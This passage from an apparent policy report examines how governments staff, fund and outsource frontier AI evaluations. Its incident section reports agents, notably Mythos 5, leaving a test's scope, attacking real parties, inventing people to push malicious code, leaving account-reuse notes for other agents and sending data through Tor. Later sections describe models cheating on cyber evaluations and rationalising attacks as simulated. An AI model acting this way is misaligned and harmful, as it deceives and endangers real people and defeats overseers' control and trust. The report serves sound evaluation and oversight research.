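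In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, as cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If the center has 25 to 45 people, those three are 7% to 12% of its staff. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November described officials reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that might not require them to leave the center. It also mentioned departures, but not how many.

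The changes of director and the shrinking of NIST are well documented, but the claim that they drove evaluators away from the center is an inference, though a reasonable one. A new director can change a team's priorities, and someone with a much larger offer elsewhere has little reason to join an agency whose plans may change in three months. Burns's removal may also discourage other people who have worked at Anthropic. But a team can still grow under an interim leader. Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was UK AISI's interim leader in May 2026, and by July the institute had more technical staff than a year earlier.

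### How UK AISI recruited faster

The British government freed UK AISI from much of the usual civil-service bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that this approach was like building "great startups within government". The institute can pay more than typical civil-service jobs do. It also piloted "Class Approvals", which GovInsider describes as a way to hire faster while keeping the normal standards for interviews and oversight.

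The British institute recruited well-known people early. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio joined the advisory board. According to Petropoulos and Reddel, both the British and the American institutes treated recruiting people from frontier AI companies as a measure of their performance. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired staff with a combined 50 years of experience at such companies. Researchers often choose a job for the colleagues, so these early appointments probably made later hiring easier.

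The work itself also attracts people. UK AISI's staff can test models before release and use a national computing programme, which few universities can match. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test it. Its researchers also have no regulations to enforce. Uuk suggests that many of them can spend all their time on advanced models, whereas the EU AI Office has well over 100 legal responsibilities.

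The EU could copy some of this, such as faster approvals, but not all of it. UK AISI started earlier and with more money (£100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU AI Office). UK AISI's growth has also slowed. It had about 90 technical staff by August 2025 and just over 100 in July 2026. A flat budget or more departures could explain the slowdown.

### Does the mission make up for the pay?

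Many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star, and Wallich believes that a sense of mission helps the institute attract experts. The institute could hardly have hired over 100 technical staff if they cared only about pay. But these accounts come from people who took the job. Nobody interviewed the candidates who refused it, and they might say that the pay was too low.

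Staff may also be willing to accept low pay for only a few years. Some call their work a "tour of duty", which suggests they plan to leave. Figures on how long evaluators stay and where they go next would show whether this is true, but UK AISI's published headcounts show only the net change in staff. An increase of 12 in a year could mean the institute hired 12 people and lost none, or hired 40 and lost 28.

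The known job moves are too few to show a pattern. Two people went from Brussels to London, where the pay is higher, and Grosse-Holz went from London to Brussels. Wallich left for a nonprofit.

The share of posts that are empty depends on how long evaluators stay and how long it takes to replace them. Suppose evaluators stay for two years on average, and replacing each one takes six months. Every post is then empty for six months out of every 30, so on average a fifth of the team is missing. If people stayed for four years, only a ninth would be missing. Cutting the hiring time to three months would have the same effect, even with two-year stays. A government that can't raise salaries may find it easier to speed up its hiring, although a team with short stays must also spend more time training newcomers.

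### Moving between developers and government

The case for hiring from AI companies is that they employ most of the people who know how frontier models work. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, argues that regulators need staff who understand "the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment". Such knowledge is especially useful at UK AISI because developers don't tell its researchers how they train their top models. Someone who has recently done similar work can better guess where a model will be weak. Evaluators who later join a developer may also improve its internal testing.

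The objection is that these people may have reasons to favour a company. Financial conflicts are the easiest to deal with. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining UK AISI, a decision he called "expensive". But selling shares doesn't remove the influence of old friendships or the hope of a future job. Evaluators could also be biased against a former employer or its rivals.

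UK AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's and Google's. This is weak evidence against the idea that its staff simply protect the companies they came from, because a team could find faults in every model and still describe some models' faults more gently.

Departures carry a different risk because an evaluator who joins a developer knows the government's held-out tests and its methods for defeating safeguards, and may know about weaknesses in competitors' unreleased models. A confidentiality agreement can forbid the evaluator to share these details, but the evaluator will still remember them.

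If the Washington Post's account of Burns's removal is right, the White House disqualified him just for having worked for one developer. The same rule, applied to every developer, would also have excluded Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, who used to work at OpenAI. A narrower rule would only stop evaluators from testing their former employers' models. That is practical in a large team, but a small team may have only two or three specialists in a field such as chemistry, so excluding one from a test could remove up to half of the team's expertise in that field.

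## What goes untested, or is tested too thinly, when a team is small?

A small team can test most of the important models if it leaves out some versions, risks and settings, runs each test only a few times, and reads few of the transcripts. Outsiders can rarely see these omissions, because a team that runs a tenth of the tests can still truthfully report that it evaluated the model. The main constraint is probably staff time rather than computing. Staff have to build the tasks, check that they work and find out what the models did, and AI systems can so far do only part of that work.

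Some questions go untested. According to IFP, for example, nobody has the resources to find out whether AI systems on the American government's classified networks have vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit.

### How the workload multiplies

The size of an evaluation is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of times the model attempts each one, as UK AISI explains in *Optimal stopping* (2026). The paper behind that post, *Knowing When to Stop*, treats 200 questions with ten attempts each, or 2,000 runs, as a representative size. That covers one version of one model in one setting, and testing more models, versions or settings multiplies the total.

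The table below is an illustration with invented numbers, not any agency's schedule.

| Choice | Number | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in one risk area | 70 | 70 |
| Attempts at each task | 5 | 350 |
| Risk areas (cyber, biological, chemical) | 3 | 1,050 |
| Tool settings | 2 | 2,100 |
| Versions of the model | 2 | 4,200 |
| Models per year | 12 | 50,400 |

UK AISI paid an average of about $10 per run for long cyber tasks, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). At that price, the year's runs in the illustration would cost about $504,000, or 5% of the American center's $10 million. Staff time is the tighter limit. If a person spent half an hour on each transcript, reading them all would take 25,200 hours, the work of about 15 full-time staff, and the whole center may have only about 26 people for technical work.

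A team in a hurry could test one version with one set of tools and attempt each task twice, which would cut the number of runs per model from 4,200 to 420.

A team that doesn't test every version of a model can miss new capabilities. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and tested a newer version about a month later. The newer version completed a simulated network attack called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, which no model had done before, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A team with time for only the first round would have reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower.

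Even the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now repeats some tests less often than it used to. On its easier cyber tasks, it averaged ten runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus but five for models from GPT-5 onwards, and it does not give a reason. It also averages five runs on its harder tasks, although each run can be 20 times as long.

### Cheap tests can understate cyber ability

Every test of an AI agent needs a cut-off, which evaluators often set in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A lower limit makes the test cheaper, but UK AISI warned in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) that such limits can make models, especially the newest ones, look less capable than they are.

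*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports runs of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It also includes existing results from two of UK AISI's own cyber tests. Ten models attempted the first, a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five models attempted the second, a 32-step test called The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens.

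Each model attempted each task five times. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced earlier material with a summary so the model could continue. Models could also submit another answer after a wrong one. The researchers ran the public benchmarks twice, once with automatic feedback on whether each answer was right and once without. In the cyber tests, models always received this feedback.

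Models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when given a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million. UK AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about two hours to about 14. An official who saw only the result from the smaller budget would greatly underestimate what these models can do.

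A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on week-long work. A lower limit also makes progress look slower. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the doubling time was more than a third shorter.

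The results outside cyber are mixed, and they depend on the token budget used as the baseline. The briefing reports a gain of about 25% on two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues start from the largest budgets in common use, already several million tokens for those benchmarks, and find that larger budgets add only 1.3 percentage points on one and 0.3 on the other. Larger budgets added about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. But they tried only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the gains varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, extra tokens made almost no difference.

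The cyber finding is solid enough to act on, but a government should be careful about extending it to biology and chemistry, because the study did not test weapons risks in either field. Agents seem to gain most when they can check their own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the software confirmed correct answers and only 9.3 when it did not. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has succeeded, so it was reasonable for the software to confirm each captured flag, but someone who follows a model's laboratory advice may not find out for a long time whether it was right.

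At $10 per run, five attempts at all 71 cyber tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which even the smallest national team could afford. Comparing models fairly costs more, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens and the team has to retest older ones at the new token budget. The success rate rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each gain costs twice as much as the one before. UK AISI says that some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens. It has begun testing models at several budgets and is looking for the smallest one that still gives a reliable answer. It does not yet know whether small-budget runs can predict the results of large-budget ones.

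### Rare behaviour and the incident of July 2026

A team that runs a test only a few times may miss something a model does rarely. An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 gives an idea of how likely that is.

UK AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, by running seven models on them 122 times in total. Internet access was on and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. In ten of the runs, an agent went outside the scope of the test and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

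Unsanctioned action occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. If every run had that same independent chance, the behaviour would not appear at all in about 42.5% of ten-run tests and 18% of 20-run tests. But the 122 runs pooled seven very different models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned action, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other. The table applies the same calculation to each model.

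| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Chance that 20 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 65% | 42.5% | 18% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 31% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 87% | 75% | 56% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | — | — | — |

A team that ran the challenge five times on each model would probably have caught Mythos 5 misbehaving but missed GPT-5.6 Sol. It would need 104 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour as rare as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, since they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved one time in ten would still have a 39% chance of showing no misbehaviour in nine runs.

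These percentages are rough because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The behaviour in some of the ten runs may have occurred only because of earlier runs. If so, it would be rarer in a fresh run, and a small test would miss it more often. The institute had also given some agents faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, which may have raised the rate, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

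### Supervising the tests

The agents' unsanctioned activity went on from 25 to 28 July before anyone at UK AISI noticed. Its security team spotted data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. The security team found the problem through general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

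OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises the report's thoroughness but questions why the institute was running such a test without better controls four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

The institute does not blame a shortage of staff, and it has more evaluators than any comparable body. Still, most of the precautions it has since adopted require skilled labour. Someone has to confirm that each task is solvable, decide whether it needs internet access, and build and watch the live monitoring. A team of 25 testing equally capable models has to do the same work.

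The incident also reduced the amount of testing. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and had several teams work on security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A smaller team would have had fewer people to continue other work during the pause.

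### What the American center has published

In 2026, almost all of the American center's published evaluations have been of Chinese models. NIST's list of the center's news includes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, followed by assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3. An earlier report covered several other DeepSeek models. The center's latest assessments of American models on either that list or the British institute's are of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the two bodies tested jointly in late 2024.

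The AI Security Institute's blog makes a useful comparison.

| Model (2026) | Published by the American center | Published by UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | None listed | Compute-budget study |
| Mythos Preview | None listed | Cyber evaluation, April |
| GPT-5.5 | None listed | Cyber evaluation |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Evaluation, April | Comparison of open and closed models |
| GLM-5.2 | Assessment | Comparison of open and closed models |
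| Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | None listed | Incident report, August |
| Kimi K3 | Joint assessment, July | Joint assessment, July |
| GLM-5.3 | Assessment | None listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | None listed | Simulated supply-chain attacks, September |

The American center has done more than the table shows. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos or Fable shortly before the government forced them offline, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. In June 2026, the government stopped it from publishing assessments, although reports on Chinese models appeared after that.

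The choice of models fits the center's mandate to assess foreign systems. Open-weight models are also easier to report on, because the center has no confidentiality agreement with their developers. The reports have practical value, since the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the institute's narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. A lack of staff may have limited the number of reports, but it would not explain why nearly all of them are about Chinese models.

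UK AISI's published record has gaps too. Its 2026 evaluations of named frontier models mostly cover cyberattacks, with some on sabotage and other misbehaviour. No headline or summary on its blog that year names a Google or xAI model. The institute says it has tested Google's models, so the gap is at least partly in what it publishes. It also has good reason to keep detailed findings about biological and chemical weapons private, but this means people outside government can't tell whether a risk went untested or the results are confidential.

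### The system cards

A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe how the model behaves and who tested it. Transformer observed in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that the American center had found. Shortly before this comparison, the article notes that UK AISI has a larger budget and staff.

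Those differences probably matter. Finding a way around a model's safeguards can take specialists weeks, and UK AISI has a dedicated red team with long-standing arrangements at both companies. But the cards alone can't show that staffing was the reason, because several other explanations fit equally well.

The American center's findings may have come too late to appear in the card if it first tested Anthropic's models only days before they went offline. The center also concentrates on what models can do for hackers or weapons makers, and a developer wouldn't list a measurement of ability as a vulnerability. It may have given the company findings that either of them preferred to keep private, especially if they involved classified matters. Developers write the cards and decide what goes in them. The administration had stopped the center's own reports and might not have wanted its findings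 in a company's document either.

Two cards are also a small sample. A better test would compare how many days each team had with each model and how many people worked on it, but neither government publishes those numbers. The cards are good evidence that UK AISI contributes more to what developers publish, but they reveal little about why.

### What AI systems can do for evaluators

AI systems already do a good deal of an evaluator's work. If they could do most of it, having a small staff would matter much less.

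Grading is the most routine example. McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade the answers on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Another AI judge stopped runs in which a model kept submitting the same answer. Ordinary programs checked the cyber and software tasks.

A team can also use software to stop testing once a model's score is precise enough or has stopped changing. UK AISI's free tool optstop does this by tracking the uncertainty in the score. According to AISI, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores in tests on public benchmarks, which covered three kinds of scoring and three levels of model performance. A team that planned only a few runs would save less. Other researchers have shortened the tests themselves. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes work on HELM, a large collection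 of language-model tests, in which cutting computing by a factor of 100 to 200 left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

These savings are most useful for measuring averages and rankings, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities often care more about a single rare success. Optstop accounts for this by requiring more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. However, it tracks the model's score, not its behavior during the task. In a test like the one in July, it could stop after the score had stabilized but before any agent had tried to deceive a stranger.

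Automated reading probably saves the most labour. After the July incident, UK AISI combined automated scans of the transcripts with expert analysis, and it has released the tools Inspect Scout and Transect for this kind of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the largest published example, a search of the company's own records after it found that Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, more than any human team could have read.

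In an earlier, smaller search, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, about 141,000 of them, but the agent missed a set. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The larger scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out behaviour that neither the first-stage scan nor Claude recognised.

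People still have to decide what counts as a problem. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A program that checks only for the captured flag would count some of those runs as successes. An AI reviewer can point out a suspicious passage, but a specialist has to decide whether the model used a clever method, exploited a mistake in the test or did something dangerous. People also still have to choose which risks to test, confirm that a task represents them and explain the result to a minister.

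### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if it detects, or assumes, that it is being tested. Hiding a test is difficult. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of its own human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

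Such awareness also makes transcripts harder to interpret. To investigate the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

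A human reader or AI monitor that took the model's reasoning at face value might dismiss the attack as harmless play-acting. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that the situation was simulated. The problem may be getting worse. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reports that its pre-deployment tests indicate that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

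More realistic tests would help, but they take longer to build and can be riskier to run. UK AISI allowed internet access in July partly to reproduce the conditions a human attacker would have. It now wants to restrict that access while keeping the tests realistic, so engineers must decide for each test which parts of the internet to allow and which to simulate.

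## How do governments buy or borrow evaluation work?

Governments buy evaluation work under contract, fund it with grants, share it in joint research projects, and borrow staff from other employers. The British government has mostly bought it. The American center's best-known partnerships are joint projects in which neither side pays the other, and the European Commission has put much of its early test-building into one tender worth about €9 million. Outsiders have mostly written tasks, supplied subject experts and run trials with human participants. Each agency's own staff still have to decide what to ask for and check the work that outsiders deliver.

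### Terms of the main arrangements

| | Who pays | Who designs the test | Access to an unreleased model | Who owns and publishes the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Agency | Agency specifies, supplier builds | Only for some work, if the developer agrees | Usually the agency |
| CRADA | Each side pays its own costs | Both | Depends on the agreement | Both sides negotiate |
| Research grant | Agency | Researcher | Rare | Usually the researcher |
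| Guest researcher | Usually the home institution | Agency's team and the guest | Possible after vetting | Usually the agency |
| Secondment | Home employer and agency agree a split | Agency | Possible after vetting | Agency |
| Fellowship | Agency or an outside funder | Fellow and agency | Possible after vetting | Depends on the funder's terms |

*These are typical terms, and individual agreements differ.*

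A contract gives the agency the most control, because the agency can require specific tests by a set date and keep them secret. But if a British or American team wants a supplier to attack an unreleased model, it also needs the developer's consent to give the supplier access.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), American law lets the agency contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money. This suits a center with a $10 million budget. But because the agency can't pay, the partner needs its own reason to do the work, such as the hope of later sales, and the agency has little control over the timetable.

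Grants are better for developing methods than for testing a particular model before its release date. The UK AI Security Institute says that in October 2024 it offered researchers in universities, companies and civil society grants of up to £200,000 each for work on the wider safety of AI in society, and that it announced 20 awards the following April. If every award were the maximum, the total would be £4 million. Because the researchers propose the questions, the institute may get useful work it hadn't thought of, or work it can't use in a test.

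Borrowed staff can do the work that is hardest to outsource, because they work within the team and, once vetted, can see the same models and secrets. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an American agency can borrow a professor for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, and negotiate with the university over who pays. The drawback is that these stays are short. If vetting takes six months of a two-year term, the professor can do the full job for only 18 months and, without an extension, the agency then has to start again with someone else.

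The American center advertised several of these routes in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 open call. It offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, at offices in San Francisco and Washington. It sought engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts, structural biologists and measurement specialists to help with 17 tasks that the AI Action Plan had given the center. During a federal hiring freeze, the center could use guest researchers to add skilled people without filling federal posts. But applicants only had to fill in a short form, so the call is better evidence of the skills the center wanted than of how much help it got.

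### Scale AI and DualChem

On 10 February 2025 Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, announced an agreement with what was then US AISI. Scale became the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale and the institute would design tests together. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models once and, if they wished, share the results with safety institutes around the world.

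Scale AI said the tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, and promised interested companies details "in the coming weeks". It presented the agreement as an alternative to the government building its own testing infrastructure, which it said would be costly, slow and unlikely to keep up with demand.

The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026, more than 20 months later and on a different subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had asked which area of national security to start with and the government had chosen chemistry. Experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly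 used openly harmful requests.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models often rated the severity of a question's dual-use risk differently from the experts. They usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

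This last result is the most useful one for a government. If risk and benefit make no difference to whether a model answers, its safeguards aren't responding to either, at least for questions of this kind. A high answer rate alone isn't a failure, because the questions are ambiguous by design and a chemist who asks about making a protein should normally get help.

DualChem provides less evidence about uplift. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the aim was to find out how much a novice could gain from a model. Counting correct answers doesn't measure that, because a novice might misunderstand a correct answer, fail in the laboratory or find the same information with a search engine. A government would need a trial with human participants to measure uplift.

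The 20-month figure probably overstates how long outside work takes, since writing and reviewing 600 questions shouldn't take nearly that long. The center's changes of name and leadership may explain some of the delay. Scale may also have done work for the government that it can't discuss. Now that the two sides have a method, a second benchmark should be quicker, and Fenkell thinks Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields.

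Still, the delay matters to anyone who counts partnerships as extra testing capacity. The agreement produced no public benchmark for 20 months, while the center badly needed more tests. The FedScoop report on DualChem also mentions no developer that had used the voluntary testing service. A capability test can become too easy within about two years, so one that takes most of that time to prepare may be out of date soon after its release. DualChem can distinguish between current models, as even the best got a third of the questions wrong.

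The partner may also divide its attention. Scale signed a memorandum of understanding with Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 (Scale AI, 2025), a year before DualChem came out.

### OpenMined and testing with secrets on both sides

The center's agreement with OpenMined, which NIST's *Announcement* (2026) made public on 27 March, covers the means of testing rather than the questions. OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes free software for analysing information without the owner having to hand it over. Evaluators often need this because a developer doesn't want to share a model's weights, a government doesn't want to reveal its held-out questions, and a hospital or an employer may be unable to share the records that would make a test realistic. When testers send questions to a developer's servers, they normally have to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

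OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing it, as ExecutiveGov explains. The owner keeps the data on its own machine. The researcher writes a program, often using dummy data, and sends it to the owner, who checks it before deciding whether to approve it. If approved, the program runs on the real data, and only the approved result goes back to the researcher. To test a secret model on secret questions, the two sides would also need a computer that neither can look inside, or some other way to protect both the model and the questions.

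If this works well, the center could involve more outside partners at less risk. For instance, a university could write an analysis of a sensitive model without receiving it. But the method restricts what evaluators learn, and they often need more than a score. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who received only the final percentages could easily have missed it. The two sides would have to agree in advance on which transcripts or extracts may leave the machine, and someone who understands the code would have to approve each program.

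The agreement covers research into such methods, and NIST did not announce a finished evaluation with it. NIST's examples are about workforce and productivity, so any use in tests for weapons risks may come later.

### From the Taskforce's partners to UK AISI's contracts

Britain relied on partners before it had a team. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead the Frontier AI Taskforce, UK AISI's predecessor, the department employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop evaluations, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework", but it had few people of its own to develop them.

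The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, in September, therefore introduced several outside organisations. The nonprofit ARC Evals, since renamed METR, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. The Taskforce planned to work closely with ARC Evals on risks "just beyond the frontier" before the Bletchley summit, and to involve the nonprofits Redwood Research and RAND. Trail of Bits would work on cybersecurity. By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partners. OpenMined, one of the 11, listed them all, including Apollo Research, the AI company Faculty and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the Taskforce had tripled the capacity of its research team in the same seven weeks.

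Contract notices are better evidence of how much each partner did than a long list of partners, because they give a sum and a task. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) describes a Trail of Bits contract for "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities". The department held no competition because, it said, only Trail of Bits could do the work. It gave the same justification for biology tests in which models could use software tools (DSIT, 2024) and for the expert attacks on models in *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (DSIT, 2024).

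The institute soon took the central work in-house. By February 2024 it had taken on 23 researchers and begun pre-deployment testing, and by May it had more than 30 technical staff. It also built Inspect itself and later set up its own red team. It still bought work from outside, and these purchases grew larger. They included a laboratory trial (DSIT, *Human Uplift Studies*, 2024), the management of a fund for new evaluations (DSIT, 2025), research on how attackers might get past safeguards (DSIT, *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, 2024), chemistry and biology tasks (DSIT, *AISI ChemBio*, 2025), and broader research (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025).

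| Contract date | Supplier | Work | Value before VAT | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £406,100 | 1 |
| January 2024 | FutureHouse | Biology evaluations with tools | £235,084 | 1 |
| March 2024 | Turing Innovations | Red-teaming with human experts | £160,750 | 1 |
| August 2024 | Imperial College Projects | Uplift trial in a laboratory | £210,281 | 2 |
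| October 2024 | Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million | — |
| November 2024 | Faculty Science | Surveys and threat models for safeguards | £298,000 to £900,000 | — |
| February 2025 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tasks, marking and human baselines | £950,000 | 3 |
| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomy | £5 million at most | 18 |

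The contracts in the table total about £10 million over almost two years. The institute's budget for 2025/26 alone was £66 million, so outside suppliers seem to have received a fairly small part of its money, even allowing for the contracts missing from the table.

Most of what UK AISI still buys is work that needs people or facilities it would be wasteful to keep permanently. The Imperial trial, for example, needed a laboratory and volunteers with different levels of biology expertise, who attempted a laboratory task with help from an internet search, a state-of-the-art language model or a human expert. Deloitte's contract covered questions, marking schemes, human scores for comparison and expert grading, and the firm expected to subcontract the laboratory studies, which made up 9% of the work.

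The Rethink Priorities contract doesn't fit this explanation. It covers cyber and autonomy, where the institute has plenty of its own expertise, yet it could be worth nearly five times as much as the four contracts before autumn 2024 combined. UK AISI seems to have bought more outside help as its own team grew, perhaps because the larger team could make use of it.

The institute also pays for help with organisation. The department agreed to pay £720,000 for a body to find and recruit experts to write the International AI Safety Report, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). The report surveys the science, and UK AISI provides its secretariat. The department paid about £64,000 for an outside review of the institute's risk assessment methods, according to a DSIT notice. In June 2026 DSIT (2026) gave Avella Security a short-term contract for security and programme support because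 the institute's work required "immediate continuity of delivery". A government that relies on a supplier for everyday work can find it hard to let the contract end, even if it would prefer to look for a better supplier.

### The European Commission's €9 million tender

The EU AI Office opened a tender in the summer of 2025, shortly before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that bids were due by 25 August and that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

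The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its notice for the tender, divides the work into six lots:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
2. cyber offence;
3. loss of control;
4. harmful manipulation;
5. sociotechnical risks, meaning harms that arise from how people and institutions use AI;
6. software, cloud support and methods for testing agents across all these risks.

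The suppliers for the first five lots have broadly the same duties. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and where to set the thresholds for concern. They then build new evaluations that only the Commission may use, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. The Commission can also ask them for red-teaming and uplift studies when needed, and they brief it regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques. The Commission is therefore buying something closer to a support service than a set of finished tests, which is sensible because tests go out of date quickly.

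FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and red-teaming, leads the consortium for the first lot, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on manipulation. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot with the Dutch research organisation TNO, several smaller firms, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. That project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

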